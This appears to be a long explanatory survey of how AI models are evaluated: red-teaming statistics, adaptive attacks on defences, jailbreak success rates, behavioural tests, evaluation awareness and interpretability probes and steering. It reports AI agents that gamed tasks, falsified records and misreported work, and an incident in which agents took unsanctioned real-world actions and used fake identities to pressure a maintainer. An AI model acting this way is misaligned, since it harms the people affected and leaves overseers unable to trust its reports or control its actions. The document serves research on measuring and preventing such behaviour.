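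They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures in them into 538 kinds. With perfect labels, it still needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify only that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the number of uses by the measured failure rate, but notes that this formula does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

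Suppose one customer message in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the travel assistant issue a refund. A test with 300 randomly chosen messages has a 99.7% chance of missing it. If only ordinary customers used the assistant, the phrase would trigger about ten refunds per million conversations. But a fraudster who discovers the phrase will put it in every message and may share it with others. The test result is accurate for ordinary customers but doesn't measure the risk from fraudsters.

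Li and colleagues call the statistical problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one try to the next, because past tests then carry no information about future tries. Their method lets testers choose tasks in different proportions from users, but they must know how much more likely each task is in real use than in the test, and nobody knows this for an attacker who has not yet appeared.

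*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed test set let through over 95% once the attacker adapted. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their rates therefore describe a determined attacker, and a casual one might do much worse. But a company that had relied on the original figures would have greatly overestimated its protection.

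### Attack success rates that cannot be compared

Many red-teaming exercises report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that there is often no sound basis for comparing these rates, as journalists and buyers do, to see which system is safer. They say a comparison is sound only if the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and both estimates are accurate. Their example is jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

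The attempt budget is the easiest thing to overlook. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The older method got one reply per harmful request. The new one got 392 (eight replies under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked out the most promising. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

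1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although with a somewhat different judge. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated tries can raise the chance of at least one success on any model whose replies vary.

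The number of queries allowed matters just as much in attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts. Attackers could make a model break its rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one query, and for most models this rose to close to 100% with ten.

Exercises also differ in the requests they use. The 160 requests came from a published set meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One is for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can give without violating any sensible reading of those policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Helpfully answering the acceptable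 ones still worsens a model's safety score.

Judges make mistakes too, and they may make more of them on one system than on another. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The authors give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes on system A and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks, while on system B the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is equally accurate on both, but it is more lenient with A. A real case was worse. A rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet,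 and a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

Even within one exercise, the choice of measure changes the picture. The 2026 competition supports at least three answers to the question of how vulnerable a model is:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
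| Saved successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more vulnerable on every measure, but by a factor of 17 on the first and about three on the second. Its 8.5% rate also depends on counting an attack as successful only if it stays hidden. Agents running on Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so without that rule the rate would have been nearly double.

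Comparing models within one competition is still much more reliable than comparing them across competitions. In this competition, the models faced largely the same scenarios, the same judges and mostly similar numbers of attackers, who did not know which model was which. However, participants could switch models whenever they liked, and the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences might matter when two models have similar results, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%.

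Attackers succeeded in about 3.4% of all attempts in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in the 2026 one. These similar rates don't show that agents had barely changed, because the two competitions used different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

### Ordinary use and the next version

Attack success rates do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know less about the conversation, but a real attacker could also do better than the average. The average includes beginners and early experiments, while a real attacker can start with an attack that already works. When the organisers reran attacks that had once beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. For someone who has one of those attacks, the relevant success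 rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

Red teaming can miss harms that occur without an attacker. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool for it, and others that skipped mandatory compliance checks. He works for ProofAgent.ai and was testing the company's own software, so he has an interest in showing that other methods fall short, but anyone can check these failures against the log of tool calls. He provoked them in hostile test conversations, but they could harm a polite customer just as easily. A red team trying to steal refunds might never notice that the assistant tells honest customers their refund is on its way when it has not requested one. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Friedler and others, who argued in a 2023 critique, written after a large public red-teaming event, that red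 teaming cannot properly assess the harms that arise once people use AI in social settings.

Red-teaming results also go out of date. Bousetouane calls traditional red teaming "often episodic", because a team may discover a weakness in one release and never repeat the test on the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that an agent that passes before release may fail after a model upgrade, a new tool or a change to its instructions. Even one setting can matter, as 30% of the saved attacks in the 2026 competition worked on the Kimi K2 model with extended reasoning and 35% worked without it.

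### Rerunning known attacks

The usual reply to this criticism is that a team can save its successful attacks as a test battery and rerun them on every release to measure changes between versions. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies can also add failures from real use to the battery, as OpenAI has done with incidents. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed similarly needed to know which areas an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix.

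Rerunning attacks takes considerable work. An attack that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing on a single rerun, so an unrepaired system may appear to be fixed. Five reruns reduce the chance that all of them fail to about 3%, but 2,679 attacks then require 13,395 runs for every version. Someone also has to keep the attacks up to date. If the travel company renames its refund tool, an attack that uses the old name may stop working while the weakness remains. Publishing the attacks is dangerous, so the organisers released only 95, all of which had failed against every closed model, and offer to run the full set on request.

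More seriously, developers can repair a system against known attacks and leave it open to others. Nasr and colleagues found that a carefully tuned prompt could block a fixed set of attacks without stopping new ones. The fall from 45% to 16% between the two Gemini models is ambiguous for the same reason. Attackers devised the saved attacks against older models, so the lower rate shows that Gemini 3 Pro resists more of the known attacks, but not how it would fare against people who spent three weeks attacking it directly.

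Gray Swan therefore plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. This should catch weaknesses that a fixed set of tests misses, but the quarterly rates will not be directly comparable, because the attackers will also have learned from earlier rounds. As with a benchmark that replaces its items, the organisers can compare rounds only if they include some older model versions each time.

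## What does behavioural evaluation show, and what does it miss?

The travel company needs a behavioural evaluation to estimate how often its assistant gives in to ordinary customers. The evaluator names a tendency, writes situations where it could appear, collects many replies, scores each one and reports a rate.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes a behavioural evaluation for code sabotage, meaning code that looks sound but contains a deliberate fault. The evaluators asked each model to write a classifier for internal use at Anthropic and implied that every case it flagged would cost the company money. They counted how often the model wrote a classifier that would quietly flag too few cases. Claude Opus 4.1 did this 0.8% of the time, and Opus 4.6 never did.

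Anthropic admits that this scenario is leading and contrived. It also used Opus 4.6 to rerun 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its coding agent, and flagged no sabotage. If the check missed nothing, the true rate on such requests is probably below one in 3,000, by the 3/n rule for clean results. The contrived scenario makes a rare behaviour likely enough to observe, while the rerun requests help estimate how rare it is in ordinary work.

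### Three ways to score a reply

Scoring these replies is harder than marking a benchmark, because most of the behaviour is in free text and often has no right answer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) uses three scoring methods, chosen by how much interpretation the behaviour needs. Parikh sends the same prompts to dozens of models, for a few dollars or less per model, and publishes every transcript and score.

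The cheapest method is exact match. The prompt restricts the model to a yes or no, or to a single word, and a program reads the answer. Parikh used it to test whether models agree more when a user seems to want agreement. He wrote 20 choices between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each model got them as neutral questions and as sentences with a tag: "Luna is the better choice, right?" Each option took its turn as the user's favourite, so that a fixed preference for the name Luna would not look like flattery. The effect of the tag is

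effect = (share of "yes" with the tag) − (share of "yes" to the neutral question).

Across 45 models, the effect of a user seeking agreement ranged from +32 to −32 percentage points. In each family, older models agreed more when the user sought agreement, and newer ones agreed less. The effect went from +4 to −28 in OpenAI's GPT models, from +7 to −32 in the Claude models and from +16 to −11 in Alibaba's Qwen models. Two models released during the study fitted the trend.

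When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more than they had with a neutral question, by 19.6 points on average, so the results for "right?" alone don't establish a decline in flattery. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since "maybe?" also softens the claim. Even so, an evaluator's conclusion about the newest models would have depended heavily on which of the two words they tried. It is also not clear that −32 is better than +32. If both names are defensible, the user's tone should presumably make no difference, and a model that says no because the user sounded confident is still responding to tone. A model can agree too much or too little, and some newer models may have overcorrected.

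Exact match can also show what models have in common, but only when more than one model is tested. Asked to pick any word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, and the word made up 41% of all answers.

Open replies need a reader. In Parikh's second method, a person reads a sample of transcripts and writes a codebook, a list of features to look for. Judge models from several companies apply the codebook to every transcript. The person then codes some further transcripts without seeing the judges' decisions. Cohen's kappa measures how well the two agree:

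κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of transcripts on which the person and the judge agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for rare behaviours. If each marks 10% of replies as flattering, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Parikh used a codebook for short scenes in which a user pressures the model. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and turns contemptuous, and in another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in in 43% of these scenes, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. How a model resisted depended more on which company had built it. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's models referred to their own nature or rules three times as often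 as the average model, while OpenAI's almost never did.

Kappa was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most of the codes behind these findings, but only 0.54 for self-citation, the code for a model that refers to its own nature or rules. The contrast between Google and OpenAI on self-citation therefore rests on the least reliable code, although careless marking alone is unlikely to produce a threefold difference. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training recipe, so Parikh treats the trend across generations as an observation and not as evidence that release date itself matters.

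The third method suits agents, because an agent leaves a record of its actions. Parikh gave coding agents a small code repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository had a right thing to do, a shortcut that looked finished, and a check the agent could not see. After each run, he compared what the agent had changed on disk with what it told the user. He tested 14 configurations on six scenarios, with three runs each. Some configurations were companies' own products, and others were models running in a shared harness called OpenCode.

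Few agents took the shortcut and reported the job as done. They differed much more when the user asserted something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code and three other configurations never silently went along with the user in six replies, while OpenAI's Codex always did. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along in three of six replies in Google's harness and in all six in OpenCode. Parikh takes this as a sign that behaviour depends partly on the harness. That is plausible given the ARC-AGI-3 results, but twelve replies are weak evidence for it. If the harness made no difference, the three replies in which Gemini did not go along would still all fall in the same harness 18% of the time.

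A separate count covered cases where an agent's final message didn't match its log of commands, because the agent claimed to have passed tests it never ran or didn't mention a destructive command it had run. Most configurations had no such cases, but Google's Gemini CLI had them in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two.

Parikh measured each tendency with a single wording and, in the chat tests, turned reasoning off where possible. He could query older models only as their providers serve them now. The prompts are public, so models may have been trained on them. He recommends using new scenes alongside the fixed ones.

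### When a model writes the test

Fixed prompts are easy to repeat, but they test only situations that somebody thought of. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic researchers, an auditor model invents the situations. It receives a description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and builds a scenario around it. It plays the user, makes up the tools and writes what they return. The model under test responds as if all this were real. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, normally from 1 to 10.

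Each target therefore faces a different conversation, and the score depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the target's tendencies. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much this matters. They ran audits of coding agents with two auditors and two targets and varied only the material that the auditor could consult. Some auditors got nothing extra and some got a real codebase as inspiration. Others got transcripts of the target's earlier work on a related benchmark. The study covered three behaviours, and the clearest results were for reward hacking, in this case the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. These are the average scores, with about 20 audits behind each:

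| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's scores range from 1.3 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale across the rows where it is the target. Someone comparing audits by two different teams could easily mistake this variation for a difference between models.

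Slater and colleagues had given auditors the benchmark's abstract along with the transcripts. When they gave auditors the abstract alone, most of the increase remained, so the transcripts had not helped in the way they expected. The auditors seem to have learned from the abstract what reward hacking looks like and how to provoke it, more than anything about the particular target. With differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts had no effect, while a library of codebases still lowered the score for three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on flattery or on compliance with harmful instructions.

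The experiment cannot show why a codebase lowers the score. The codebase may tie the auditor to a setting where the behaviour is hard to provoke, so that the low score understates the tendency. Or the target may behave better because the task looks more like real work, in which case the higher scores from invented settings overstate what users would see.

Using models as judges adds further uncertainty. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5, which refused too often, and then averaged the scores of three other models. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). No person scored the transcripts, so this agreement does not show that the scores were right. Judges may also favour models from their own family. Anthropic gave several Claude models the same transcripts and told them that either Claude or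 a rival had produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were more lenient when told the transcripts were Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points out of ten. The test measured only the effect of the label, and a judge that recognised a related model's style without one might behave differently.

Petri is well suited to finding behaviours that nobody has written a test for. Anyone who uses it to compare model versions has to keep the auditor, its material and the judges the same.

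### From conversation to agent work

How a model behaves in conversation may not predict how it behaves when it works with tools. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to reward hack during training on coding tasks. After safety training with chat-like prompts, it looked aligned in chat-like tests, but its misaligned behaviour persisted in agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

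The result does not hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran some of the same evaluations on OpenAI's o3 model partway through its training and found no misaligned behaviour. But they also report, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that the model falsified records in 95.2% of samples in a different test, where the instructions pushed it hard towards a goal. Good behaviour in one set of evaluations therefore doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations.

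Sometimes a test reveals a tendency it wasn't designed to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. To find the limit of what the models could do, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

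The overall rate is 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44. These rates are hard to apply to other settings, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is there. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

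The evaluation's score depended on solving the challenge, so it would not have revealed any of this. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and researchers then read the runs. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have overlooked. It has not established when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and its analysis so far has given mixed results.

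### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias the measured rate of a behaviour in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models may refuse harmful requests because they recognise a safety test, or comply because they treat the request as hypothetical. An agent may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it mistakes real people for characters in an exercise.

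*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use. The researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them to classify each one. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result in this study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with newer transcripts and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each commercial family.

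Such a score can depend partly on factors unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues had six models classify real conversations that each of the six had produced. All six rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. Scores also depend on the questions, because a set that works well on one model may work badly on another. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming the model answers honestly.

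Evaluators often search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, to find out what models notice without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI did this in 2025 with an experimental training run from o3's development. Such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests while the model was learning to solve harder tasks, before any safety training. They stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not just started mentioning tests everywhere. OpenAI says these remarks influenced how often the model misbehaved.

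Comparable reasoning seems to be much rarer in real use. OpenAI searched a sample of ChatGPT traffic for any reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader category than remarks about tests, and confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The models differed, so the ratio between the two figures means little, but the large gap suggests the alignment tests did not look much like ordinary work.

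It can also be unclear why a model stops remarking on tests. In the record-keeping test mentioned above, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to distinguish the two.

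Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six openly available models for unspoken awareness of being tested. In all six, the activations in at least one layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The prompts whose activations looked most test-like did not reliably draw more remarks about testing either, and the rank correlation stayed below 0.19. The models are fairly small. The test prompts also differed from the ordinary ones in topic and length, so the separation in activations may partly reflect those differences. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring outputs will miss a model that acts on awareness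 without expressing it.

An outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable, according to an Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. METR, another organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment and rated the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

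Anthropic's measure of the model's stated awareness of being evaluated had improved since the previous version. But in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company warned that the model was "often able to distinguish evaluations from real-world deployment" without saying so. He agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

### How much difference does awareness make?

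Some researchers doubt that evaluation awareness matters much. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reach this conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. A model's remarks about being tested may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analysed about 32,000 replies from six models and found that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than such remarks did.

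Other experiments found a substantial effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to the prompt saying that this was an evaluation. The note made almost all the models mention testing more often, and it greatly reduced the bias. The paper infers that the bias seen without the note was probably not a product of hidden awareness, because the note should have changed nothing if the models had already silently recognised the test.

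These findings conflict less than they seem to, for three reasons. First, a note telling a model that it is being tested is a much stronger signal than a passing suspicion in the model's reasoning. Second, comparing replies that mention a test with replies that do not is weak evidence about cause, because an odd or extreme prompt may produce both the remark and the refusal. Third, if awareness makes a model refuse more in half the situations and comply more in the other half, the average may hardly change. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) supports this last explanation. It found that different ways of reasoning about a test are associated with different behaviour, and it advises evaluators to report how often each kind occurs instead of one overall rate. Evaluators therefore have to measure the size of the effect for each tendency, and a small average in one study does not justify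 ignoring the effect in another.

Awareness is a particular problem for anyone comparing versions. Let q be the share of test conversations that a model recognises as tests, r₁ the rate of some behaviour when it does not recognise the test, and r₂ the rate when it does. The evaluator measures

rate = (1 − q) · r₁ + q · r₂.

Suppose the travel company's assistant gives way to 12% of angry customers when it thinks they are real and 2% when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 10% of the test conversations, its measured rate is 11%. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate is 6%. The company would report that the problem had nearly halved, even though the assistant treated real customers the same as before. Counting remarks about testing does not solve this, because the evaluator would miss the tests that the model recognised without saying so, and would therefore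 underestimate how often it recognises them.

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. In the Petri study, using a real codebase raised the judges' realism ratings for audits by Grok 4.5, from 6.3 to 7.5 with one target and from 6.8 to 8.3 with the other. But these were also the audits in which using the codebase lowered reward-hacking scores most. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding detail may not stop a model from recognising an implausible request as a test. Evaluators can also rerun real requests, as Anthropic did with 9,000. If they have access to the weights, they can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested.

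Apollo Research argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that testing the final model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. It wants outside assessors to also examine earlier checkpoints, the training tasks and how the developer responded to warning signs. This kind of examination revealed the rise in o3's remarks about tests, and testing only the released model could not have shown when that rise happened.

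## What does interpretability show, and what does it miss?

Interpretability can provide evidence missing from a model's replies, for example that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this evidence in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In the small open models discussed below, each list has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat a list as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can then measure the distance and direction from one point to another, or move a point and see how the reply changes.

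### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose the travel company wants to know whether its assistant can tell true claims about refunds from false ones. A researcher records the activations for 1,000 customer messages, half of them containing a false claim, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(claim is false) = σ(w · h + b)

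comes out near 1 for the false claims and near 0 for the true ones. Here h is the activation vector, w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ is the curve from the formula for capability. If the probe also classifies new messages correctly, the activations contain information about whether a claim is false. The model may still not use that information when it replies. The probe may also have learned something that tends to accompany false claims, such as an angry tone.

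A researcher can train a probe only for something they have already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that breaks each activation vector into a few components from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the vector from them. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, the f's are the strengths of the components (never negative), and λ sets the penalty for using many of them at once. Researchers call the components features. A person or a language model names each feature after reading the texts in which it is strongest, so the names are informed guesses.

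Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction d and adds some multiple of it at one layer:

h′ = h + αd.

If the replies change as expected, the direction influences behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. When the strength α is too large, models produce empty or garbled text.

Researchers have also trained language models to put activations into words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. An activation oracle answers questions about a sequence of activations, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of a single activation. Anyone can read the text that both produce, but it may be wrong because a language model generates it.

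### A trait as a direction

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used directions to follow character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. To find a direction, researchers run the model under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that call for its opposite, and average the activations in each condition. The trait direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

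d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

To compare two versions, they put the same neutral questions to both, average each version's activations and project the averages onto the direction:

change = h̄(new) · d − h̄(old) · d.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 6) with the trait and (2, 2) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). If the average on neutral questions is (1, 2) for the old version and (2, 3.5) for the new one, their scores are 2.2 and 4.0, so the model has moved 1.8 units towards the trait. If the new version's average were (5, −1) instead, the model would have moved almost three times as far, but its score would still be 2.2, because the score only changes with movement along d.

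*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores can detect emergent misalignment during training. This occurs when training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For each of four small open models, the researchers computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction came from ten sets of instructions, five for the trait and five against it, combined with 30 questions.

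They then trained the models on seven datasets and, every ten steps, asked the current checkpoint 115 neutral questions. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its reply. They fitted a statistical model on four of the datasets to predict the rate of misaligned replies from the seven changes, and tested it on the other three. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if a judge model rated more than 6% of its usable replies as misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

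| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms, though this compares one direction with seven. Seven directions for harmless qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered as well as their number.

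Harmless training can also change a model's activations a lot. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the models, the harmless training moved the trait scores about 70% as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still separated the two conditions fairly well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as how far the scores moved.

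The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its main advantage is that it costs less than the behavioural tests, so a developer can run it on every checkpoint and reserve the tests for the checkpoints it flags.

The monitor also transferred poorly. On a larger Qwen model that it had not been fitted to, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and after refitting on that model's data it still missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, even after refitting. A developer who changes the base model between releases therefore can't assume that the old monitor still works.

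The trait names also need caution because the directions overlap, so a higher sycophancy score may partly reflect a change in honesty. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which used Chen and colleagues' method to build its directions, started with nine traits and kept only three that were roughly independent of one another. Nghiem and colleagues advise reading their seven scores together rather than as separate measurements of seven traits.

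### Steering a model out of test mode

Evaluators can use steering to make a model that recognises a test behave as it would in real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They needed a model known to behave differently under test, so they trained one on documents describing it as a model that adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a function accepts) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The documents also said that a certain cue always meant a test. They then trained the model further to strengthen the habit in test settings.

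Adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. The researchers had computed the vector from the model as it was before this training, so they did not need examples of the behaviour they wanted to expose. However, they had trained the habit in deliberately and it was harmless. A model that behaves well under test for more complicated reasons may be harder to steer.

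Developers have applied the idea to commercial models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Heidari and colleagues had found only a weak correlation between test-like activations and remarks about testing, but when they steered models the other way, towards the test-like side, the models made more such remarks. The signal therefore has some influence on what a model writes. The largest effect was more than three times as strong in a 7-billion-parameter model as in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

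Steering vectors do not always have the effects their names suggest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which their effects varied widely between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A vector meant to suppress awareness of a test might also make the model less cautious in general. The evaluator would see more bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model had been hiding it. As a control, the evaluator could add a random vector of the same length. This would show how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour, but it wouldn't rule out a side effect specific to the chosen direction.

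A model might also notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had altered their activations. The best model detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts that were not in its training, with no false alarms. Noticing the change did not help the models resist it, and on a test of factual questions they were easier to steer than before the training. Although these models were trained specifically for detection, evaluators cannot assume that a model will not notice steering.

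### The case for requiring understanding

Some researchers want the standard for releasing a model to include interpretability, or something that serves the same purpose. Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, accepts behavioural tests for measuring capability, because a developer can train a model directly on a task and the training will penalise it for holding back. But a deceptive model that behaves well already scores well, so nothing in training or testing pushes it to reveal itself.

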